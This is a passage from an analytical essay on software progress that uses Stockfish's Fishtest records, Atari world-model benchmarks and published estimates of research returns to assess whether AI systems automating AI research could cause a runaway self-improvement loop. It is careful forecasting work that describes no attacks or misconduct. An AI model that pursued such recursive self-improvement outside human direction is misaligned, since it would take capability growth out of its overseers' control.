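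Later programs went further in that direction. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program may make only 100,000 decisions in each game, which is about two hours of play. Many entrants learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and then practise inside it. One of them, DreamerV3, takes 4 to 4.5 hours per game on a single graphics card, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). DQN had trained for nine and a half days. The number of frames therefore fell 500-fold, but the running time fell only about 50-fold, and on a much faster card. Compute per frame must have risen well over tenfold. (The two programs don't reach the same scores, so this compares budgets and not efficiency at a fixed level.)

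The benchmark limits experience but not compute, so a better score may reflect more computing. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an average of 110.4% of the human score with one model for all the games, after about 3.5 hours of training per game. The paper's rerun of STORM, an earlier program, scored 114.2%. The newer program comes close to that score with fewer parameters, an advantage that a ranking by score alone would not show. Compute can also determine which programs get tested. The study that timed DreamerV3 left DIAMOND, another world-model program, out of its full comparison because running it on all 26 games would have required too much computing.

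## Research effort and its returns in Stockfish

Ratings, reruns and training costs measure how much programs improved, but not how much work that took. A forecaster needs to know both, because a tenfold gain from a constant amount of work is a much better sign for future progress than one that required the work to grow a hundredfold. Stockfish has unusually good records of the work because since 2013 its developers have accepted or rejected changes to its play by testing them on one public system, Fishtest.

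### How Fishtest works

Volunteers provide Fishtest's computing power by installing a small program, the worker, which plays test games on their computers, according to Stockfish's *Get involved* page. Stockfish's description of Fishtest explains that the worker compiles the engine for the volunteer's type of machine, plays a batch of games and uploads the results. A central server manages the queue of tests and stops each one when the result is statistically significant.

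Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains the stopping rule, a sequential probability ratio test. The number of games is not fixed in advance. As results come in, the server recalculates how much more likely they are if the patch (the proposed change) makes the engine stronger than if it makes no difference, and it ends the test when the evidence is strong enough either way. Most patches have to pass twice, first in games of about ten seconds per side and then in games of about a minute, so a bad patch usually fails before it has used much computing time.

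It took around 170 days of one processor core's time to confirm that a January 2026 patch gained Stockfish one or two Elo points. The patch changed how the search carries over its record of which moves have worked well, and NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) lists its test results. Each stage of testing ended when the log-likelihood ratio reached 2.94 or −2.94, which means the results were 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The first stage took 115,520 short games, in which the patch scored 50.19%, a gain of 1.3 Elo points. The second took 63,672 long games, in which it scored 50.29%, a gain of 2.0 points. The total time is based on the FAQ's estimate that one core plays four short games in about two minutes and four long ones in about twelve.

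Few programmers could afford the computers for this testing on their own. In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Linscott reported that Fishtest, the distributed testing system, had run on up to six computers at once and played 400,000 games in its first weeks. By 2023 Stockfish's developers could run tests on tens of thousands of cores. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

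### The law of motion

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared the number of these tests with the engine's improvement. They used a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the program needs half as much compute for the same strength. The left side is the growth rate of A, its increase per year as a fraction of its present level. I is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

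The exponent λ describes how the growth rate responds to extra effort at a given time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is often below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how past progress affects present progress. If β is positive, the same effort brings slower growth as the software improves, presumably because people find the easier improvements first. If β is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

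The returns to research effort are the ratio r = λ/β. To see why the ratio matters, suppose that effort grows at a steady rate and efficiency has settled into steady growth too. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well. That is possible only if the fall in A^(−β) exactly offsets the rise in I^λ, which means

$$\beta \times \text{growth of } A = \lambda \times \text{growth of } I.$$

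Each percent of growth in effort then sustains r percent of growth in efficiency. If AI systems do the research themselves, r = 1 can be the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

### An estimate just below one

Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 from Elo into efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day, on the advice of a major contributor to the project. Because progress is irregular, they added random variation to the law and allowed for occasional large jumps, like the one when Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020. They looked for the parameters that made the actual history most likely.

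| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these exponents, doubling the number of tests per day raises the growth rate by 31%, while doubling the engine's efficiency lowers it by 28%. To keep growth steady, the number of tests per day has to rise 2.3-fold every time efficiency doubles. The estimate of r is below 1, but its 95% range runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so a value above 1 can't be ruled out.

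The finding that effort matters could not be taken for granted. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same law to productivity in the American economy, they could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect. Researchers and productivity had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that almost 70 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Stockfish's tests and its efficiency rose together less closely. If the tests had no influence, an apparent effect this strong would occur only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 80% of the Stockfish data and tried to predict the rest. Including the tests made the remaining data about 16 times as probable, which they describe as only a slight advantage.

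A much simpler method is to divide the average annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency, 55%, by the average annual growth in the number of tests, 23%. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

The division is valid only in the steady state described above, and Stockfish was not in one. With an r of 0.825, 23% growth in tests would sustain only 19% growth in efficiency. Stockfish did much better because a project can make progress without increasing its effort. If Fishtest had run the same number of tests every day since 2013, the growth in effort would be zero and the division would give an infinite r, although each year of testing would still have improved the engine. In the law of motion, A depends on all the effort so far, and a young project can double that total in a year without increasing its annual effort.

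Solving the equation with the fitted exponents and the two average growth rates gives efficiency growth of more than 100% a year at the start of the period and below 30% at the end, still falling toward 19%. The engine's ratings show a similar slowdown. Stockfish gained 120 points in its first twelve months on Fishtest, but at most 90 in the two years after version 17. Its developers credit up to 46 of those points to version 18 and up to 44 to version 19. The simple division attributes the fast early growth to the growth in testing, but most of it came from testing having just begun.

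### From Elo to efficiency

All of this depends on how one turns rating points into efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used the formula

$$\text{efficiency gain} = e^{\Delta E/142.987}$$

where ΔE is the gain in Elo. Since 142.987 × ln 2 is 99, every 99 points count as a doubling.

The constant appears to come from three small experiments. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish gained 4.67, 12.20 and 20.85 points in one-minute games from being 4%, 8% and 16% faster, each with an error of about 2.6. A straight line through zero, fitted to these gains against the logarithm of the speedup, has a slope of 142.987. The formula therefore extrapolates from speedups of at most 16% to a total gain of roughly a hundredfold or more. The constant also depends on the length of the games. In ten-second games, the same fit gives 146 points per doubling.

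Some comparisons that testers have also made directly, by varying the compute, provide a check:

| Comparison | Elo gap | Factor from the formula | Factor in direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13, self-test ratings | 631 | 83 | 32 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, CCRL ratings | 379 | 14 | 32 |
| One version with 8 times the thinking time | 218 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, ten-second games | 165 | 3.2 | About 6 |
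| Stockfish 14 and 17, one-minute games | 164 | 3.1 | About 16 |

The 32-fold figure is from hippke's match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. The formula gives more than twice that with one set of ratings and less than half with the other. Matches between versions of one program exaggerate its progress. According to the Stockfish FAQ, this happens on Fishtest partly because a patch is more likely to pass if it suits the openings used for testing, so its gain may shrink with other openings. CCRL's ratings understate progress because draws compress them. Stockfish's developers also warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, especially when a pool includes weaker engines.

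Because the formula is exponential, it magnifies differences in the measured rating gap. In one set of very fast matches in *Useful data*, Stockfish 15 led Stockfish 7 by 555, 628 or 661 points, depending on the openings, which convert to gains of 48-fold, 81-fold and 102-fold. The gap also varies with the time limit. In Computer Chess Index (2026), version 18 leads version 9 by 470 points at the shortest time limit and by 268 at the longest, which convert to 27-fold and 6.5-fold.

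An error in the constant causes an error in r. If a doubling of compute adds fewer points than the formula assumes, the same ratings represent more doublings of efficiency, and β falls in proportion while λ stays the same. At 73 points per doubling, the rate in the match with eight times the thinking time, r would be 1.12 instead of 0.825. Scaling the gains down so that Stockfish 13 is 32 times as efficient as Stockfish 3 would lower r to 0.65. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends partly on a conversion based on three short experiments.

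The formula's error changes over time, so a single better constant would not fix it. Applied to self-test ratings, the formula gives 0.8 efficiency doublings a year between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 and 0.5 between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, which looks like a clear slowdown. The direct tests give about 0.6 doublings a year for the earlier period. For the later period, they give 0.8 in ten-second games and 1.3 in one-minute games, so progress seems to have sped up.

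Both descriptions are accurate in their own terms, since a doubling of compute adds fewer points at a higher level of play. But β measures how much harder progress gets, and some of the slowdown behind the estimate of 0.476 probably comes from the formula. Correcting this would tend to lower β and raise r. The size of the change is hard to estimate because the direct tests cover only two pairs of versions and used different time limits.

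### Effort, luck and outside help

The fitted law treats the number of tests as a cause of progress, but progress may also affect the number of tests. Developers and volunteers might do more when a promising idea appears. Progress and testing would then rise together even if the extra tests contributed little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. It would be too low if people instead worked harder when progress stalled. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing effort, which might be the case if a large donor of computers withdrew for private reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but found none that was both plausible and well recorded, so they left the problem uncorrected.

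NNUE is another difficulty because this one event accounts for so much of the record. Jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon even in simulations of the fitted model, which allows for jumps. Erdil and colleagues deliberately placed the cutoff after NNUE in the test that predicted the last fifth of the data. With an earlier cutoff, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version of the model happened to handle the unexpected jump better. They also note that different reasonable ways of modelling chance lead to substantially different values of r.

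The number of tests also does little to explain why the jump happened when it did. Programmers had originally developed NNUE for computer shogi. The jump's measured size also depends on the volunteers' machines. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the lead over the last version without NNUE is larger when more of those machines have the newest vector instructions. Since then, outside work has become a regular part of Stockfish's development, because its networks learn from Leela's evaluations. A count of Fishtest's tests leaves out the computation behind those evaluations.

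Tests also differ in how much effort they represent. Around the release of version 11, Stockfish's developers changed the statistical thresholds and the openings used in tests. By the FAQ's rule of thumb, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much computing, so a small improvement can take far more computing to test than a large one.

The human work behind a test varies even more. One test may follow weeks of thought about a new search technique, while another may be a fourth attempt at adjusting a number. The FAQ's guideline is four or five attempts, beyond which a lucky pass becomes too likely. If the developers' thinking grew only half as fast as the number of tests, r measured against thinking would be 1.65. If the relevant effort grew twice as fast as the tests, r would be 0.41. Erdil and colleagues discuss the difficulty of choosing a measure of effort as a general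 problem. For chess, one could count the people working on the leading engines or all researchers working on game-playing programs, and in a new field the narrower count tends to grow much faster.

For a forecast about AI, the distinction between running tests and thinking matters more than the exact number. An automated researcher would supply ideas and code, whereas Fishtest mostly supplies computing power. Thinking and computing power both grew over the period the Stockfish estimate covers, so the estimate can't show how much additional thinking would have achieved with the same computers.

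### Four fields with less data

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. For these they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range | Dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
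| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

One growth rate can't determine several parameters, so Erdil and colleagues began with a broad assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5, and used the single observation in each field to narrow it. The ranges in the table are much narrower, but some of the narrowing comes from the model. For example, they had to choose a typical speed of progress to start from, and where observed progress was much slower, the calculation tended to attribute part of the difference to diminishing returns.

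The medians are all above 1, but SAT solvers are the only field whose whole range is above 1. They also have the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time, rather than measuring it, from Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and from the usual assumption that hardware doubles every two years. That conclusion depends heavily on whether algorithms or hardware are counted first. The high r also reflects the slow growth in the number of SAT researchers, about 8% a year. If other people's ideas contributed to the solvers, the true effort may have grown faster and r would be lower.

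Efficiency is measured differently for vision and reinforcement learning. The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a network, and the reinforcement learning figure comes from Dorner's work on how many frames of a game a program must process. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from the institute where all three researchers worked, points out that neither measure is quite right for a model of self-improving software, which requires a measure of how much compute a finished system needs to run.

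Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the other four and calls it "some weak evidence" against accelerating progress from software alone. It still considers returns above 1 very plausible for software in general, though it doesn't regard the evidence as strong. Even for Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues think additional controls or a different form of the model could plausibly overturn the finding that the number of tests affected progress at all.

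## A model of self-improvement on fixed hardware

Stockfish plays the games used to test changes to it, but people think of the changes. If an AI system could do AI research, each improvement to its software would increase the research effort going into the next one. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on r, the returns to research effort. People used chess to argue about such loops long before Erdil and colleagues estimated r for Stockfish.

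### Chess in the intelligence explosion debate

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public debate about the idea in late 2008.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much an AI system would gain by reinvesting its improvements in itself. The gain could be very small if each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing, because the returns would shrink with each round and the process would soon stop. Chess seems to fit this pattern, since an unchanged program needs exponentially more computing for linear gains in rating, but Yudkowsky also pointed out that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware.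 Deep Blue was rated around 2700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3202 on a Q6600 processor, for which Yudkowsky gave a figure of 2.4 billion.

The comparison is weak. Deep Blue did most of its searching on special chess chips, and floating-point operations don't measure their work. The figure of 2.4 billion appears to be the Q6600's clock speed, but each of its four cores can do several operations per cycle. The reruns of old engines are much better evidence that chess software improved a great deal.

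Yudkowsky's more lasting suggestion was to model how chess programs improve as a function of computing resources and engineering time. Erdil and colleagues later did something close to this. Yudkowsky also described a deliberately naive feedback loop. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers running on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, so speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe the numbers, but expected such feedback to push progress well above its old trend.

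Yudkowsky described Hanson as expecting a more gradual change, in which AI raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system gets far ahead, though Hanson had not confirmed that this summary was fair. Chess supported this view to some extent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that progress had sped up once developers of open-source chess programs shared their improvements, and this made a world of many AI projects exchanging ideas seem less implausible to him.

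MIRI, which published Yudkowsky's paper, collected the data in Grace's report to inform this debate, according to its *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. Hanson saw an early draft of the report and discussed it in Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*. The post quotes several cases in which software had kept up with hardware or overtaken it. In one, a calculation became 43 million times faster, with a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. Such figures suggest that rapid software progress is possible, but they don't show what would happen on fixed hardware, because computers were improving throughout.

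### The loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the fixed-hardware case with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, or three months' work for two researchers. The third takes 18 papers, or four and a half months' work for four researchers, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

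If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers doubles too.

The law of motion that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish gives the general rule. A is the efficiency of the software, λ describes how strongly progress responds to effort, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If a fixed stock of compute c runs all the researchers, their effort is cA. Putting this in place of human effort gives

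$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}(cA)^{\lambda} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Since c is constant, the growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. In other words, progress accelerates only if r, which is λ/β, exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes

$$2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's naive loop has the same form with λ = 1 and β = 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

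The changes are much smaller with Stockfish's λ of 0.392. The table gives times as multiples of the first doubling time and uses the same λ in every row.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | 10 doublings | 30 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.825 (Stockfish) | 6% longer | 13.2 | 79 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 | 30 | Never |
| 1.2 | 4% shorter | 8.2 | 16.8 | 22.6 |
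| 2.4 | 15% shorter | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2 they take 8.2 times as long as the first doubling, and at Stockfish's r of 0.825 they take 13.2 times as long. The difference is much smaller than it looks from the last column. The two cases move far apart only after many more doublings.

The infinite column can't describe a real system. After 80 doublings, a task that used to take 10²⁴ operations would take only one. At r = 1.2, those 80 doublings take about 22 times as long as the first, and all the later ones happen in the last 3% of the time before the equation reaches infinity. Well before then, software would approach the minimum amount of computing a task requires. As it did, r would fall below 1 and progress would slow, even if r had started well above 1.

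Stockfish's r could be 0.65 or 1.12, depending on how Elo is converted to efficiency. With an r of 0.65, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take 21 times as long as the first. With an r of 1.12, each would take 3% less time than the last, and ten would take 9 times as long as the first. For comparison, Epoch AI gives a median r of about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole. With that r and Stockfish's λ, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last.

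These results assume that the amount of compute stays fixed. If compute grew at a steady rate, then under the same equation, the growth rate of software with Stockfish's exponents would settle at 4.7 times that of compute instead of falling indefinitely. An r just below 1 therefore rules out a runaway loop on fixed hardware but still allows fast progress if hardware keeps growing.

### From image recognition to AI research

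Eth and Davidson take their values of r mostly from Erdil and colleagues. They give image recognition, with a median of 1.4, more weight than chess because it is closer to the leading AI systems. They also make a rough estimate for all of computing, where the typical algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems while programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests an r of 4, but this shortcut greatly overstates r for Stockfish, and Eth and Davidson give the result little weight.

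They then raise the estimate, because the published figures leave out some kinds of progress. Techniques such as fine-tuning improve a model after its main training, and AI systems gain new abilities as well as needing less compute for old ones. Accounting for each might double r, so their best guess for recent AI research is 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers can't keep running more and larger experiments, and they lose the easy gains from being first to design algorithms for a new scale of machine.

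Training could also slow the loop, since each new generation of AI may take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that researchers could use part of every gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, researchers could cut the next run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain for a larger model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

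In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden went further in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and tried to forecast the size of the acceleration. Their estimate of r starts from image recognition and changes at each step:

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
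| Fine-tuning and other improvements after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The evidence for these steps varies a lot. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden use 2. The cut from 3 to 1.7 is based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown, who held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Multiplying by 9/16 removes gains that may have depended on larger machines. The last cut assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, and that software will have become a thousand times as efficient by 2030.

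The final value is close to the initial one only because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Davidson and Houlden allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. They assume a log-uniform distribution over that range, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is a little under 60%.

Starting from chess would lower the odds that r exceeds 1. If Stockfish's 0.825 were adjusted in the same proportion, it would end at about 0.7, and with the same margin of error, r would exceed 1 in only about a third of cases. This isn't a better estimate, since some of the adjustments make sense only for systems that learn, but it shows roughly how much the result depends on the choice of field.

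### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much intellectual labour, but they don't expect software to improve 900 times as fast, because a larger workforce duplicates more work and still has to share the computers for experiments.

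Davidson and Houlden estimate the first speed-up by combining several rough sources. Five AI researchers' answers to a direct question imply software progress about 10 times as fast as now. Their estimates for the separate sources of the speed-up imply 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. (Stockfish's λ would give about 14 for 900 times as many tests, but a fixed stock of computers couldn't run them.) Davidson and Houlden choose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

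They then estimate how far software could improve. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and they assume that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold gain. They add guesses about further gains from better data, better learning algorithms and closer coordination between AI systems, for a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

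With the inputs drawn at random from these ranges, the simulation gives these odds:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year's worth of progress here includes gains from both more compute and better software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of the total, so matching three years of total progress with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. They put software's recent doubling time at three months, so six years' worth is 24 doublings.

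The odds for three years depend mainly on the first speed-up. If r stayed constant, and progress responded to extra labour as in their median case (an exponent of 0.3, in place of Stockfish's 0.392), the 24 doublings would take this many months:

| First speed-up | r = 0.825 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63 | 36 | 25 |
| 8 times | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| 32 times | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Raising r from 0.825 to 1.2 makes the 24 doublings two and a half times as fast, while going from the lowest initial speed-up to the highest makes them 16 times as fast. If r is 1, the pace stays constant after the first jump, and any speed-up of at least 6 produces three years' progress within one year. Under the range for the speed-up, the chance of that is 60%, the same as in the full simulation. The headline odds therefore come mostly from a judgment about how much faster AI research would go on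 the day AI took it over, and they are weak evidence about whether the loop accelerates.

If r were far below 1, the eightfold speed-up would fade quickly. At 0.4, the bottom of the range, the 24 doublings would take about 150 years. Forecasts of ten years' progress in one year also depend more on r, because they hold only if r stays high for a long time and the limits of software are far away.

Davidson and Houlden tested two other versions of the model. Adding time to retrain each generation barely changed the results. Letting AI speed up research gradually over five years, before it can do all of the research, raised the odds of ten years' progress in a single year to 32%. They attribute the increase to that version's more optimistic values for r and the limits.

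### Guesses inside a formal model

Some readers objected that equations and a simulation make these guesses look like measurements. One asked why better data should make learning up to 300 times as efficient, rather than 3,000 or three million times, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The same critic noted that much of the estimate of the first speed-up comes from asking five people, and worried that hurried readers would mistake the paper's formality for evidence.

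Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing it down lets others check the reasoning and put in their own numbers. The guesses about limits came from asking people with relevant expertise how software might improve on the brain and how much each improvement might add. Davidson agreed that these were the least reliable inputs and dropped the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it estimates. The paper includes the warning "garbage in, garbage out".

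Davidson also tested how much the limits matter by raising the maximum software gain beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The odds of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the odds of ten years' progress in one year rose from around 15% to around 25%. The criticism therefore weakens the forecasts of very large jumps much more than the forecast of a three-year jump. For the three-year jump, the first speed-up is the input that most needs better evidence, since surveys and a simple formula are weak support for it.

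Another objection is that the model converts a more capable AI into an equivalent number of ordinary ones, but a brilliant researcher may have ideas that no number of average researchers would have. Davidson responded by measuring what a small increase in ability is worth and assuming that further increases are worth the same. Games give some reason to doubt that such conversions work for large differences in ability. Stockfish 13's advantage over Rebel 6 was worth a factor of 800 at a level Rebel could reach, but at Stockfish's full strength the factor would be enormous and might not exist.

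### Which result from games fits the loop

Better software matters in the self-improvement loop because it lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or run them faster. The corresponding measure from games is the compute-equivalent gain.

A share of Elo doesn't show how fast software improved. In the summary of the six-field report, Grace puts the gains from algorithms at 50% to 100% of those from hardware. Two fields could both be at 100% even if software and hardware doubled in efficiency every year in one and only every ten years in the other. The share also leaves out how much research the gains took, which is the other half of r.

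Reasoning from playing strength can lead to the opposite mistake. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argues that there would be no intelligence explosion if designing machines had the diminishing returns found in chess. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after a time T it has grown by about T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. But chess ladders show diminishing returns to searching longer for a move, which is different from searching for a better program. If intelligence in this equation means efficiency, the equation implies an r close to zero, whereas Stockfish's record suggests 0.825. A steady gain of 50 Elo points a year is linear on the rating scale, but at 70 points per doubling, efficiency doubles every 17 months.

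The gain from better algorithms also depends on the level of play. Effective compute, as usually defined, ignores this, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges the simplification. For a self-improvement loop that runs only on today's computers, the closest historical figure is Christiano's estimate that twenty years of ideas were worth a 50-fold increase in compute at the 1995 level of play. The much larger factors at later levels include gains that programmers could make only with later machines.

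Gains in training efficiency also have to be separated from gains in running efficiency. KataGo cut the compute needed to train a strong Go player fiftyfold, but that didn't by itself let anyone run fifty times as many. Davidson and Houlden reason that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a finished system only two- to fourfold. When they count running compute alone, they lower the figure of 1.4 from image recognition to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute finished models use. The Stockfish estimate suits the loop better here, since it measures the compute an engine needs to play. But Stockfish's developers had more and more computers to test their ideas on, while researchers in the loop would have only the ones they started with.

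## Whether software progress needs growing computing power

Software and hardware improved together in every field where Erdil and colleagues estimated r. The main objection to using the record of games to forecast software progress on fixed hardware is therefore that it may not show what software can do alone.

### Three ways hardware can drive software

Some algorithmic ideas help more when a program can do more computation. Late-move reductions and null-move pruning, for example, added nearly twice as many rating points to the engine Ippo in four-minute games as in six-second ones, because it searched further in the longer games.

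Programmers also need compute for testing and tuning. Confirming the January 2026 patch that gained Stockfish one or two points took about 170 days of computing on one processor core. Dailey estimated that a core in 2010 was about 100 times as fast as a 1995 PC, so that PC would have needed at least 47 years to play the same games. A gain ten times as large needs only about a hundredth as many games, which the PC could have played in half a year. A programmer in 1995 could therefore confirm large gains but not such small ones, and small changes account for at least half of chess software's improvement since then.

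Programs that learn need compute for training as well. AlphaZero used about 41 chip-years to learn Go before it was ready to play anybody.

If the stock of computers stopped growing, it would affect these three routes unequally. Ideas that help at today's scale would keep working, but they would not gain the extra value they would have had on next year's machines. Better software can, however, reduce the computing power needed for testing and training. KataGo reduced the computing power needed to train a strong Go player about fiftyfold, so the same chips could have trained about fifty such players. Much of the later argument depends on whether a fixed stock of chips means a fixed amount of research.

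### The ceiling in the CES formula

Researchers can make up for missing compute to some extent, by choosing experiments more carefully or stopping bad ones early. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the CES formula, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of intellectual labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight of compute relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, progress requires both, and the more negative ρ is, the less a surplus of one helps.

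A negative ρ limits how much adding researchers can speed up software progress when compute is fixed. As L grows indefinitely, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and with K at 1 the formula reduces to Y = α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited researchers, however able, would speed up progress at most 32-fold. The table gives this maximum and the speed-ups for smaller numbers of researchers, also with compute fixed and equal weights.

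| Labour, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that compute could stop a software-only loop early. Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), reconstructs their argument. The Epoch researchers had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so they used one for American manufacturing, which a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval implies is about −0.4. At that value, the ceiling is less than six times today's pace. Published estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

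The ceiling depends as much on the equal weights as on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, raising compute's weight from half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, while reducing it to one third raises the ceiling to 243.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the economic estimates come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research would raise it by several factors of ten. The estimates also mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, businesses find ways of working that make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ come out closer to zero. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise research this way in days or weeks.

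Another argument is that the estimates count extra workers but not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every employee were as good as the company's best. The median answer was six times. This suggests that ability matters a great deal, but if the formula counts a brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones, L rises and the limit stays the same. To get past the limit, smarter researchers would have to need fewer experiments, not just come up with more ideas to test.

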